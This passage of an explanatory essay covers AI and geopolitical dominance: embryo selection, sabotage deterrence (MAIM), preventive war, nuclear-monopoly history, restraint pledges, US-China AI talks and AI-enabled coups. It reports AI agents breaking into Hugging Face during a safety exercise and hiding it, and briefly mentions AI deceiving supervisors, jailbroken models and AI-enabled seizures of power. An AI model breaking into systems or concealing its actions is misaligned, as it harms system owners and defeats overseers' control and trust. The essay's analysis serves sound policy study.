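Nucleus's 19 per cent and the 14 per cent ceiling measure different things, so the company's claim could be true. Nucleus tested its score on people who had taken a short reasoning test, then adjusted for the test's errors. Researchers have put that test's reliability at about 0.6, so 19 per cent of the variation in underlying ability would be only about 11 per cent of the variation in actual test results, which is below the ceiling. Outsiders would need the company's formula to check the claim properly.

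Assuming ten embryos is also optimistic. Five is typical for one IVF cycle, and older women usually have fewer. Some embryos fail to develop after transfer. If each had a 50% chance of leading to a birth, parents would often have to use their second or third choice, and the expected gain from ten embryos would fall by about a quarter. Parents who also select for health or height give up part of the gain in intelligence.

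Nobody has yet compared predictions with how selected children turn out as adults. *Foretelling the Future* (2025) notes that most of the evidence comes from modelling. According to City News Service's *Super babies?*, the world had perhaps a few hundred genetically screened children in 2025, and the oldest were just over five.

A government could be less concerned than parents are about how individual children turn out. Even if Nucleus's figure is right, the higher-scoring of two siblings would be the cleverer only about 64 per cent of the time. But across hundreds of thousands of births, chance differences between children would largely cancel out, and the government would get close to the average gain.

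### Editing embryos

Scientists edit embryos with CRISPR or newer gene editors that can change a single letter of DNA. If the edit works in every cell, the child will carry it and can pass it on. The editor may miss some cells or change DNA in the wrong place. A clinic can test a few cells, but the rest of the embryo may differ from them.

Gene editing suits diseases caused by a single faulty gene. It is much harder to use for intelligence because so many genetic variants affect it. Suppose each correct edit added a fifth of an IQ point. A gain of 10 points would take 50 edits. If each edit had a 99 per cent chance of working without harm, there would be about a 61 per cent chance that all 50 did. At 95 per cent each, that chance would fall to about 8 per cent.

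Scientists also often don't know which variants to change. A polygenic score can use a marker that lies near the variant that affects the brain, because people tend to inherit the two together. The marker helps to choose an embryo, but editing it would do nothing.

The companies in this field say they want to prevent disease. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin Genomics, which tests its gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos. The company is also using other human cells to test editors designed with AI. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that a similar company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. The article also describes a 2025 meeting in Berkeley where people discussed using genetic engineering to make children smarter and stronger.

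### Several generations in a laboratory

Iterated embryo selection would repeat the choice without waiting for anyone to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom's paper describes four steps:

1. Test a group of embryos and choose those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn the cells into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine these to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large, then use an embryo to start a pregnancy.

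They suggest that each round might take six months or less, so five rounds would take two and a half years at most, compared with more than a century for five ordinary generations. If each round gained as much as selecting one embryo from ten, five rounds would add about 58 points with a perfect predictor, 36 at Nucleus's claimed accuracy, and 18 with the academic score.

These totals are probably too high. Each round uses up some of the genetic variation. It also reshuffles the DNA, which separates markers from the variants they stand for and makes the score less accurate. Cells can also pick up mutations in the laboratory. Nobody knows how well a score predicts the abilities of someone whose genes lie far outside the normal range.

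*Choose the best of your virtual children* explains that the method also risks inbreeding. A laboratory would need many donors, or would have to use part of its selection to remove harmful variants. Either would tend to make the children less closely related to the parents raising them, which might deter many families.

The main obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. In 2016 Japanese researchers produced live mice from eggs made from skin cells, but human cells have proved harder. In 2025 a team in Oregon put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and fertilised them. Most of the embryos soon stopped growing, and the rest had abnormal chromosomes. According to City News Service, a company called Conception, backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, wants to turn blood cells into eggs.

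*Iterated embryo selection*, an EA Forum entry, reports a median forecast of the first birth from such cells by 2033. Iterated selection would probably take longer, because the process would have to be reliable enough to use several times in a row. Medical research might pay for much of the work. In an abstract included in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow suggests that laboratories could use repeated generations to study inherited disorders.

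### What a national programme could achieve

Suppose selection raised the IQ of a tenth of a country's newborns by 10 points. The average for all children born that year would rise by only one point, but the number with very high scores would rise much more.

| IQ above | Usual number per 100,000 births | Number with the programme | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 15,866 | 17,973 | 13% |
| 130 | 2,275 | 2,960 | 30% |
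| 145 | 135 | 220 | 63% |
| 160 | 3.2 | 7.1 | 125% |

The increase is larger at the top because very high scores are rare. More than six times as many people score between 135 and 145 as score above 145. A gain of 10 points moves that whole group above 145, so the selected tenth has about seven times the usual number of people above 145.

The United States has about 3.6 million births a year, so this programme would add about 3,000 people with IQs above 145 to each year's births, an increase of about 63 per cent. The increase would be about 32 per cent with the 7-point gain that Nucleus claims for ten embryos, and about 11 per cent with a 3.5-point gain. These figures assume typical parents. If mostly highly educated couples took part, the programme would probably add more people above that level.

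Selecting for intelligence in a tenth of US births would require roughly four times as many IVF births as there are now, with every IVF couple taking part. *Emerging embryo-selection technologies are currently 'little more than snake oil'* (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026) gives the cost of one cycle as $15,000 to $20,000. One customer told CBS News that she had paid Nucleus about $10,000 for embryo testing (*A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*). Two cycles and the tests would cost perhaps $50,000 a child, or $18 billion a year for 360,000 children. That is about 2 per cent of US military spending, so a determined government could afford it.

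Time would be a greater difficulty. A child born in 2028 would turn 25 in 2053, so selection could not give a government a strategic advantage before the 2050s. Even then, the effect would build slowly. If careers last 40 years, each year's births make up only about a fortieth of the workforce. After ten years of selected graduates, there would be only about 16 per cent more workers above 145 than there would have been without selection.

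A state could find much of the talent it needs among living adults. The United States could admit 3,000 exceptional foreign scientists in a year and have them at work within months. China, with about four times as many people as the United States, could try to use more of the talent it has. If IQ scores had the same distribution in both countries, China would have four times as many people above 145. A 63 per cent increase in the number of people above that score among one year's births looks modest by comparison.

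### Safety, consent and copying

Embryo selection doesn't change anyone's DNA, so most of the physical risk comes from IVF, which is uncomfortable and can endanger the mother's health. Selection may also have unwanted effects on the child. Carmi Lab points out that genetic variants linked with higher IQ are also linked with anorexia and autism. Editing embryos is riskier because a mistake could pass to later generations.

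Doctors' organisations have mostly opposed embryo selection for now. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called polygenic screening "a nascent and unproven technology" that clinics should not use on patients. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026) confirms that the screening isn't part of standard care.

American law nevertheless allows parents to select embryos for intelligence. Britain lets clinics test only for approved medical conditions. NPR reports that using edited embryos to make babies is illegal in the United States, and China made it a crime in 2021, after the He Jiankui affair. A government that wanted a programme could change its laws, though it might first have to persuade voters. *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which 13 to 28 per cent of people approved of testing embryos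 for intelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom compare these figures with attitudes to IVF before the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in 1978. Approval rose sharply once people could see a healthy child. Approval of selection might rise in the same way, but IVF gave infertile couples a baby they could not otherwise have, while selection would put fertile couples through an invasive procedure for a gain they might never notice. Governments from Hungary to South Korea have spent heavily on persuading people to have children naturally, with modest results.

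Rivals could easily copy embryo selection. Most large countries have IVF clinics and gene-sequencing laboratories, and researchers publish much of the data behind polygenic scores. Scores built from Europeans' data would work less well in China, because a score predicts best in people like those whose data went into it (*Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening*). If a score lost 40 per cent of its accuracy there, a gain of 7 points would fall to about 4. But Chinese researchers already have large collections of Chinese genetic data and could build their own scores if they measured enough people's intelligence.

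A country could not easily hide hundreds of thousands of births a year either. Its rivals would have more than 20 years to respond before the first selected children started work. Rivals that began five years later would be five years behind in a programme that changed the workforce by a percentage point or two a year. Iterated selection would be easier to keep secret and could produce much larger gains, so it might give a more serious lead, but the country would still have to wait for the children to grow up.

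### Bostrom's biological path, and enhancement instead of AI

Bostrom treated biology as one of several possible paths to superintelligence. *SRG 4*, a reading guide to the second chapter of his book, reports his view that genetic technology might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived. He saw particular promise in iterated selection and in genetic "spell-checking", which would remove the harmful mutations everyone carries. He expected much less from brain-computer interfaces.

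A reader of that guide applied I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion to people who make ever cleverer people. But a person takes more than 20 years to become a researcher, while a software company can release several new models a year. The guide concludes that most of the paths probably lead to machine superintelligence eventually. This seems likely because a society of much cleverer people would also be much better at building AI, unless it chose not to build it.

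Some people hope an enhanced generation would choose not to build advanced AI, or would at least build it more carefully. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, an organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, want an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they suggest that enhanced people might later be clever enough to work out how to build it safely. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) notes that Shulman was a research fellow there when he worked on his paper with Bostrom. The Berkeley Genomics Project, a charity that promotes human genetic engineering, has ties to the rationalists, an online community that worries a great deal about AI. Undark reports that the project held its 2025 meeting at the community's usual meeting place.

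This plan depends on the halt, because if companies keep improving AI, they will probably have made the crucial decisions long before the first enhanced children can help. A reader of *SRG 4* also objected that smarter people can have more dangerous ideas. Selecting for intelligence with a polygenic score doesn't select for caution, and an exceptionally able generation might build a dangerous AI sooner. The plan makes most sense for a world whose governments have agreed to wait several decades. A state trying to dominate the others with AI would be working against that agreement.

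### Would AI and enhancement strengthen each other?

AI could speed up enhancement by designing better gene editors, finding relevant genetic variants and helping researchers turn stem cells into eggs. Researchers would still need intelligence test results from very large numbers of people, and they would have to watch the first children grow up to learn whether a method was safe. Because AI could not shorten childhood, even a government that skipped the safety checks would wait two decades for its first enhanced engineer.

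That delay weakens the case for combining AI with enhancement. An AI able to transform human genetics within a few years would probably be good at other research too, and could do the work the enhanced people were meant to do. The exception would be an AI that is unusually good only at biology, which might make large enhancements possible while leaving most difficult work to people. So what the enhanced children could add depends on what AI can do when they start work, around 2050.

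If AI stalled below human level, people would still make most discoveries and important decisions, so a larger supply of exceptional people would be valuable. Enhancement would matter about as much as a very good education policy, with benefits that built up over a lifetime. But AI would not have given the leading state an overwhelming advantage for enhancement to add to, and rivals would have decades to copy its AI and start their own enhancement programmes.

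Enhancement would add most to an AI lead if AI continued to make experts' work more valuable without replacing them. An official who once directed ten analysts might direct 10,000 AI agents, so one good judgement would affect far more work.

A state would need few such people, however, and it could look for them in its existing population. More than 450,000 Americans should score above 145 if scores follow the usual curve. If a tenth of a state's 200 million adults had gained 10 points from selection, the cut-off for the cleverest 1,000 would rise by only about three and a half points. That figure is rough because IQ tests can't reliably measure people at that level, but a programme that affects millions of births would add surprisingly little to the ability of a small group at the top. A better way of choosing officials might do more, since governments often ignore the clever advisers they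 have.

If AI surpassed enhanced experts, their extra ability would matter much less. In chess, for example, a person working with a program could still play better than the program alone in the years after computers began to beat the world champion in 1997. Programs then improved so much that most human corrections made their play worse. Raising the human partner's IQ by 10 points would not have changed that for long.

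People might still have to decide what the AI should aim for and check whether it was obeying them. Greater intelligence could help them do this, especially if the AI were trying to deceive its supervisors. But a state that led in AI in 2030 would have to choose those supervisors from adults born before anyone sold embryo selection for intelligence.

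## What rivals would do, and whether the leader would use its advantage

Turning a lead in AI into factories and weapons would take years, and other countries could use that time to try to stop the leader. If they failed, the leader would still have to decide whether to use its advantage.

### Would other states unite against the leader?

States balance when they build up their own forces or join an alliance to keep one state from becoming strong enough to control the others. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states tend to join the weaker side, because no world government would protect them from the stronger one after it had won. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer wrote that great powers try to dominate their own regions whenever they see a good chance. He expects other powers to resist, though each would rather leave the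 fighting to somebody else. Napoleon's France, Germany (twice) and imperial Japan all tried to dominate their regions, and coalitions defeated them.

William Wohlforth thinks a large enough lead keeps other states from joining forces or arming against the leader. He argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that the United States was so far ahead in wealth, arms and technology that other states had little reason to try to match it. Rivals that form an alliance also have to agree on who pays and who fights, and the alliance may break up if the leader offers one member a good deal. Suppose the leader has 40 per cent of the world's military strength. The others have 60 per cent between them, but if quarrels and duplicated effort waste two-fifths of that, they can use only 36 per cent.

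Both sides can find support in history. No alliance formed against the United States in the decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, but China has since built up its forces and moved closer to Russia, as Waltz's theory predicts. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), by Wohlforth and several colleagues, looks beyond modern Europe and finds that balancing often failed. The Chinese kingdom of Qin, for example, conquered its six main rivals by 221 BC, partly by dividing the alliances against it.

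Wohlforth's argument works better for a state that is already far ahead than for one that is still pulling ahead. The United States became the only superpower because the Soviet Union collapsed. A country that pulled ahead through AI would do so while its rivals were still strong, and for a time they might see where it was heading and still be able to stop it. They would have years to organise if it advanced slowly, but if it advanced very fast, it might be too far ahead to stop before they had agreed on a response.

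### Countries that control scarce supplies

A country too weak to fight the leader may still make something the leader needs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it gets their mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Taiwan makes most of those chips. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips use, and Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals.

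China showed how well this kind of pressure can work in 2025, when it restricted exports of rare earths in reply to American tariffs. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply of these metals, which are used in the magnets of electric motors. Ford had to close a car plant for a week, and the United States agreed to a truce.

Smaller suppliers could bargain in the same way for access to the leader's best models. They could also block foreign takeovers of their robot makers and chip-equipment companies, which will become more valuable as AI improves. A group of rich democracies might even build its own frontier model. They could afford it, at a possible cost of around $500 billion over four years. But they would need roughly 3 million of the best American chips, and probably American AI to help write the code, and Washington could withhold both.

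The United States could also retaliate against its suppliers. ASML's San Diego factory makes the light sources for its best machines, and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection. If these countries stopped exports, it would slow the leader's next chip factories, but its existing chips would keep running.

This leverage also lasts only until the leader can make the missing part itself. If that would normally take ten years of research and construction, and AI made both five times as fast, it would take two years. The suppliers would therefore have to act early, while the leader was still a good customer and an ally, and before anyone could be sure how it intended to use its lead.

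### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

A stronger rival could attack the AI itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this threat already discourages states from trying to dominate through AI. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear stand-off known as mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence would first spy on the project, then secretly sabotage its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on its data centres, and as a last resort bomb them.

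To make this threat more stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow some inspection so that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would be harder to maintain than nuclear deterrence, in which a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone would recognise. Under MAIM, a state has to strike first, in peacetime, because of what it thinks a rival's AI might become, and its target is a data centre that also serves hospitals and banks.

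IAPS breaks the idea into three premises and estimates how likely each is, assuming the United States leads:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent). This means that the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power.
2. If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage (about 60 per cent).
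3. If both of those hold, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM accurately describes what will happen. The figures are one analyst's judgement.

China might not see the danger in time. According to IAPS, influential people in China are more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Chinese spies could find out what an American company was building, but it would be much harder to predict how the technology would change the balance of power. A sudden breakthrough in algorithms could also catch China unprepared. If progress were steady and took months or years, China would probably notice.

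There is also no obvious moment to attack. The United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a crisis. IAPS answers that vague threats can still deter. NATO has never said exactly what would lead a member to shoot down a Russian jet, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no member ever would.

The leader could hide its AI underground or spread it over many sites. This would take money and time, and the rival might catch up during the delay. The rival might also claim to have planted a hidden fault in the leader's models. Even a false claim could make generals afraid to rely on them.

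Destroying the leader's AI chips may delay it less than expected. Suppose its stock of chips doubles every six months. In the next six months it will receive as many new chips as it has now, so even if it lost every chip today, it could replace them all in that time. This assumes that the factories keep delivering and that the leader has buildings and electricity for the new chips. To cause a longer delay, an attacker would have to destroy power stations or chip factories too, or keep attacking, and either would look much more like war.

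The most extreme measure IAPS considers is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which could ruin electronics across the United States and set AI back by years. China would be far more likely to start with cyberattacks, which countries already carry out against each other. It could then escalate gradually, leaving time to negotiate. It might also offer to limit its own AI, since the United States would be unlikely to agree to stop while China went ahead.

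People who want MAIM to work have reason to keep data centres easy to attack. IAPS notes that they might oppose the highest level of computer security, because a rival that can see into a project and disable it with software is less likely to use missiles. Few governments would accept weaker security, especially as it would also make theft easier. Quiet sabotage that delays the leader by some months seems plausible, but a stable arrangement in which both superpowers leave their best AI exposed for years seems much less likely.

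### When a rival might start a war

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even though the rival poses no immediate threat. A simple inequality shows when one might seem worthwhile:

s × d × u × L > w × W

Here s is the chance that the attack works, d is the chance that the leader would otherwise gain a decisive advantage, u is the chance that it would use that advantage to end the attacker's independence, and L is the loss if it did. On the other side, w is the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, and W is the loss from that war.

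If s, d and u are each 50 per cent and the two losses are equally bad, an attack makes sense only if the chance of nuclear war is below 12.5 per cent. If d and u both rise to 90 per cent, the attacker would accept a risk of up to about 40 per cent. So a state might start a war over AI, but only if it were fairly confident about several things that nobody can be sure of now.

Researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, Hendrycks and his co-authors think it very likely, while RAND researchers led by Zachary Burdette think it very unlikely. Rendall and colleagues say it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless activity, citing a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack in the race for advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues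 add that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists.

Past behaviour mostly supports the sceptics. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, but neither country did. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but none of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons.

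Rendall and colleagues point out, however, that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to keep the balance of power from shifting. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes many of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would raise the stakes in any crisis there, and a war over the island could lead to attacks on data centres.

### The Manhattan trap

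*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for the United States racing to superintelligence also implies that China has a strong reason to attack the American project before it is finished. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. If they did not, China would not be racing and the United States would have no need to. But a Chinese government that understands this would also see that an American superintelligence could end China's independence.

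There are three reasons China might not try to stop a US project. China might not understand what was at stake, which contradicts the argument for racing. The United States might keep the project secret, which is probably impossible at that scale. Or China might think it could win, in which case the race is close and the United States could lose it. Katzke and Futerman also argue that a race makes a state more likely to lose control of its AI and its democracy more likely to collapse.

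This is a good argument against racing openly, though governments can understand a danger only partly or too late. Supporters of racing would be unwise to rely on China taking superintelligence seriously only after it has lost the chance to respond, since they keep publishing plans that China can read.

Whether states can avoid the trap depends on what they want most. The table shows one country's payoffs in two games, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

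| | Prisoner's dilemma: restrain | Prisoner's dilemma: race | Trust dilemma: restrain | Trust dilemma: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival restrains | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Rival races | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the trust dilemma, a country would prefer that nobody race, and it races only because it fears its rival will. With these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Katzke and Futerman believe the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because winning it is so dangerous. If they are right, states could avoid the race by checking that their rivals are holding back.

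Rendall and colleagues expect a superintelligence project to be fairly easy to identify, because it would look very different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful, since the most advanced AI companies now use the same data centres to serve customers and to develop new models. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware.

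Tan (2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion about a race that has already begun in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Suppose winning is worth 10, and whoever deploys the AI runs a 20 per cent risk of a disaster in which every country loses 100. The expected loss from the disaster is 20. A country that is certain its rival will deploy can expect −20 if it waits and −10 if it deploys first. It therefore deploys, although both countries would have been better off if neither had, since each would then have got zero. A worse disaster would not change the choice, because it would lower both figures by the same amount.

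RAND's Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon found in 2025 that fear of disaster could make cooperation stable, provided the expected harm was greater than the benefit of coming first. Their result differs from Tan's mainly because they modelled countries that had not yet chosen whether to race, while Tan assumes the rival is already going ahead. If one country's restraint would persuade the other to stop, the size of the disaster matters again. Tan also assumes the country in second place gets almost nothing. If the winner had to give half the prize to the loser, neither country would gain by coming first.

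### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical case of one country holding a decisive weapon is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The United States also had the world's largest economy and most powerful navy. It didn't use these advantages to take control of the world, and people often cite this as evidence that a leading state would restrain itself.

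The United States had very few atomic bombs for most of its nuclear monopoly. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that there were nine in July 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in July 1948. The military kept them in pieces, and 39 people needed more than two days to put one together. In 1948, roughly 30 aircraft could carry them, all in a single unit in New Mexico.

American planners doubted that atomic bombs would win a war. During 1948 their plans grew from attacking 20 Soviet cities with 50 bombs to attacking 70 cities with 133. In May 1949 a military committee led by General Hubert Harmon estimated that bombing 70 cities might kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry. But the committee thought this would not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning much of Western Europe.

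Some people wanted to use the monopoly anyway. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. He wanted to prevent a much worse war after both sides had the bomb. He thought Stalin would probably give in, but he admitted in a 1959 interview that he had been prepared for war if Stalin refused, because he saw no point in making a threat he wasn't willing to carry out.

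In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, representing the American government, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the mines. The authority could inspect any country, and no government could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto, and the talks failed. It was already working on its own bomb, and the plan would have left the United States as the only country that knew how to build one.

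The American atomic monopoly didn't even frighten Stalin into giving way on smaller matters. In June 1948 he cut off road and rail access to West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but these could not carry atomic bombs. The Western countries supplied the city by air until Stalin ended the blockade.

The United States did not turn its nuclear monopoly into dominance partly because it lacked the means, so the case is weaker evidence of American self-control than people suppose. By 1948 the country had brought most of its soldiers home, and few voters wanted another war. Washington also thought it had more time than it did. The CIA's best guess in 1948 was that the Soviet Union would have a bomb in mid-1953.

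The mid-1950s are a better test of whether a leading state would use its advantage. The United States had well over 1,000 nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union's perhaps 150, and Soviet bombers would have struggled to reach American cities. In 1953, President Eisenhower wondered whether a duty to future generations might require starting a war before the Soviet arsenal grew. By early 1955, his official policy rejected preventive war. But an attack would have put Western Europe at terrible risk, so the United States still held back partly out of fear.

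An AI leader might go through a similar period, when it has made a breakthrough but built few weapons with it. If its factories could produce thousands of these weapons within months, as American factories could not in 1946, a four-year monopoly would give it ample time to build a large arsenal.

### Why leaders hold back

Bostrom gave several reasons why people might decline to use a decisive strategic advantage. Most people want more wealth and power only up to a point. A president who already leads the richest country on Earth would gain little from ruling two more, and could lose everything in the attempt. Leaders may follow moral rules that forbid conquest whatever the benefit. They may not be sure they have the advantage. The officials and generals who would have to act together may distrust each other. A takeover could also kill many people.

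AI could weaken several of these reasons. Better forecasts would remove some of the doubt, and machines would replace soldiers who might die or refuse orders. A takeover that worked by disabling weapons and computers might kill so few people that it no longer felt like a war. IAPS distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes success almost certain, from an overwhelming one, which also means the state would lose almost nothing by using it. A state with only a decisive advantage might still hold back because a takeover would reduce its trade, distract it from growing richer or put a few of its cities at risk.

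Moral rules and the limits on what people want would still restrain the leader, and a country getting rich from AI would have less need of anyone else's land. But fear could matter more than greed. A government might believe that its lead would soon disappear, that the next country to build superintelligence would be crueller or more careless, and that it had one chance to prevent this. Russell's reasoning was more or less the same. Such reasoning would let decent people justify closing every foreign AI laboratory by force as self-defence.

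### Promises that rivals could believe

A leader that didn't intend to dominate would want its rivals to know that. *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses how the United States could convince other states that it would not threaten their survival even if it became able to. Convincing them would lower u in the inequality for preventive attack. If s is 50 per cent and d is 90 per cent, a rival would accept up to about a 40 per cent risk of nuclear war when u is 90 per cent, but only about 14 per cent when u is 30 per cent.

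Two problems make such promises hard to believe. A penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might not deter it after AI had made it many times richer. Its leaders could also want different things once they had more power, or be replaced, and a president cannot guarantee what the one elected four years later will do.

Spending money to show goodwill doesn't do much to reassure rivals, because an aggressive government would gladly pay too. It has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack. A public promise is a little better, since breaking it would damage the country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and a state that no longer needed other states could ignore their opinion of it.

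*Demonstrating Restraint* therefore looks for measures that would be costly to undo or that would take away the ability to attack:

- **Rules for AI systems.** Developers could train American models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. People can often trick models into breaking their rules, and a model might invent a useful technology that the military could then use without it.
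- **Oversight by Congress.** A law could require the president to consult Congress before any first strike. One earlier bill covered only combat involving the armed forces and lasting more than a week, which might leave out a quick attack by machines.
- **Chips held abroad.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked anyone, that country could destroy them. The holder would have to act before American forces seized the chips.
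- **Weapons that only defend.** Engineers might build weapons that could fire only in response to an attack.

Governments could start on the first two now. The others are speculative, and the paper concedes that the United States is currently very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty. IAPS doubts that anything a state did before gaining a decisive advantage could bind it afterwards.

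However, a promise that nobody fully believed might still reassure China enough to make war look like the worse choice. China doesn't know whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or how Washington would use it. It may also think that any advantage would be temporary.

### A democratic coalition

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed a different way to make a lead safe. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, keep the best ones from its adversaries and use AI to gain "robust military superiority". It would offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it. As the coalition grew, its remaining opponents would be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same deal. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell.

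The coalition would include most of the countries that control scarce supplies, giving them less reason to use those supplies against the United States. Its offer also resembles the prize-sharing in Tan's model, since a country that expects a good share has less reason to fight. But the offer comes with a threat. The Soviet Communist Party lost power and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and Katzke and Futerman note that talk of an "eternal 1991" gives the Chinese and Russian governments a clear reason to fear for their survival.

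China may not be racing to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues see no sign of an all-out effort to do so in its public behaviour. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says people associated with the United States have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing. China could still start racing if it came to believe it was already in a race.

### Calls to slow down, and talks with China

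In September 2026 Amodei himself asked for a slower pace. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between them on how fast to advance, and cooperation between countries. President Trump disagreed. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and he said that America would stay ahead of China.

Later that month, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed at the White House to hold regular talks on AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next meeting would take place by November. According to announcements from both sides quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments will discuss the technology's risks and benefits and set up a channel to warn each other about incidents. The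 White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. China calls them an AI dialogue in its text, so it has not agreed to negotiate about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

Recent accidents gave both governments a reason to want such a channel. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it. If agents like these broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the accident for an American attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to disclose to each other.

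On 10 November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi would advance the US-China dialogue on AI in Shenzhen the following week, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new safety rules because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

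None of this limits how powerful an AI either country may build, and neither side has agreed to inspections. The channel could prevent an accidental war, but it would do little to reassure a government that feared domination. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He told a panel that China is still close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. That belief also gives China less reason to risk a war over American AI, but China would find it harder to keep believing this if the gap widened.

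## Who would hold power inside the dominant state

If the United States ever used AI to dominate other countries, particular people would have decided to do it, such as a president, a group of generals or the heads of the company with the best models. They might have seized control of their own country first. Seizing control is hard for a small group today because rulers need soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse.

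### Why rulers have needed other people

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, chancellor of Germany. The army would not fire on them, so the elected government fled. But civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and millions of workers went on strike. He gave up after four days because he could not run the country without their cooperation.

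Soldiers can also refuse orders. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The commander of the special forces later testified that he had not carried out an order from Yoon to drag lawmakers out. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote down martial law, which lasted about six hours.

A plot that needs many people is also hard to keep secret. If each person has a 5 per cent chance of giving it away, a plot involving 20 people has about a 36 per cent chance of staying secret, compared with 86 per cent for a plot involving three.

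AI could remove these limits by doing the work of the people who might refuse. A strike wouldn't matter much if machines could do the strikers' jobs, and a ruler with robot soldiers wouldn't have to worry that they would refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a dictator today has to keep his army and police content or afraid, but with enough obedient machines he could dismiss them, along with his closest allies.

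### How AI could help someone seize power

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar examine this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that is better than the best human experts at weapons design, hacking, persuasion and planning, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. Nobody has such systems yet.

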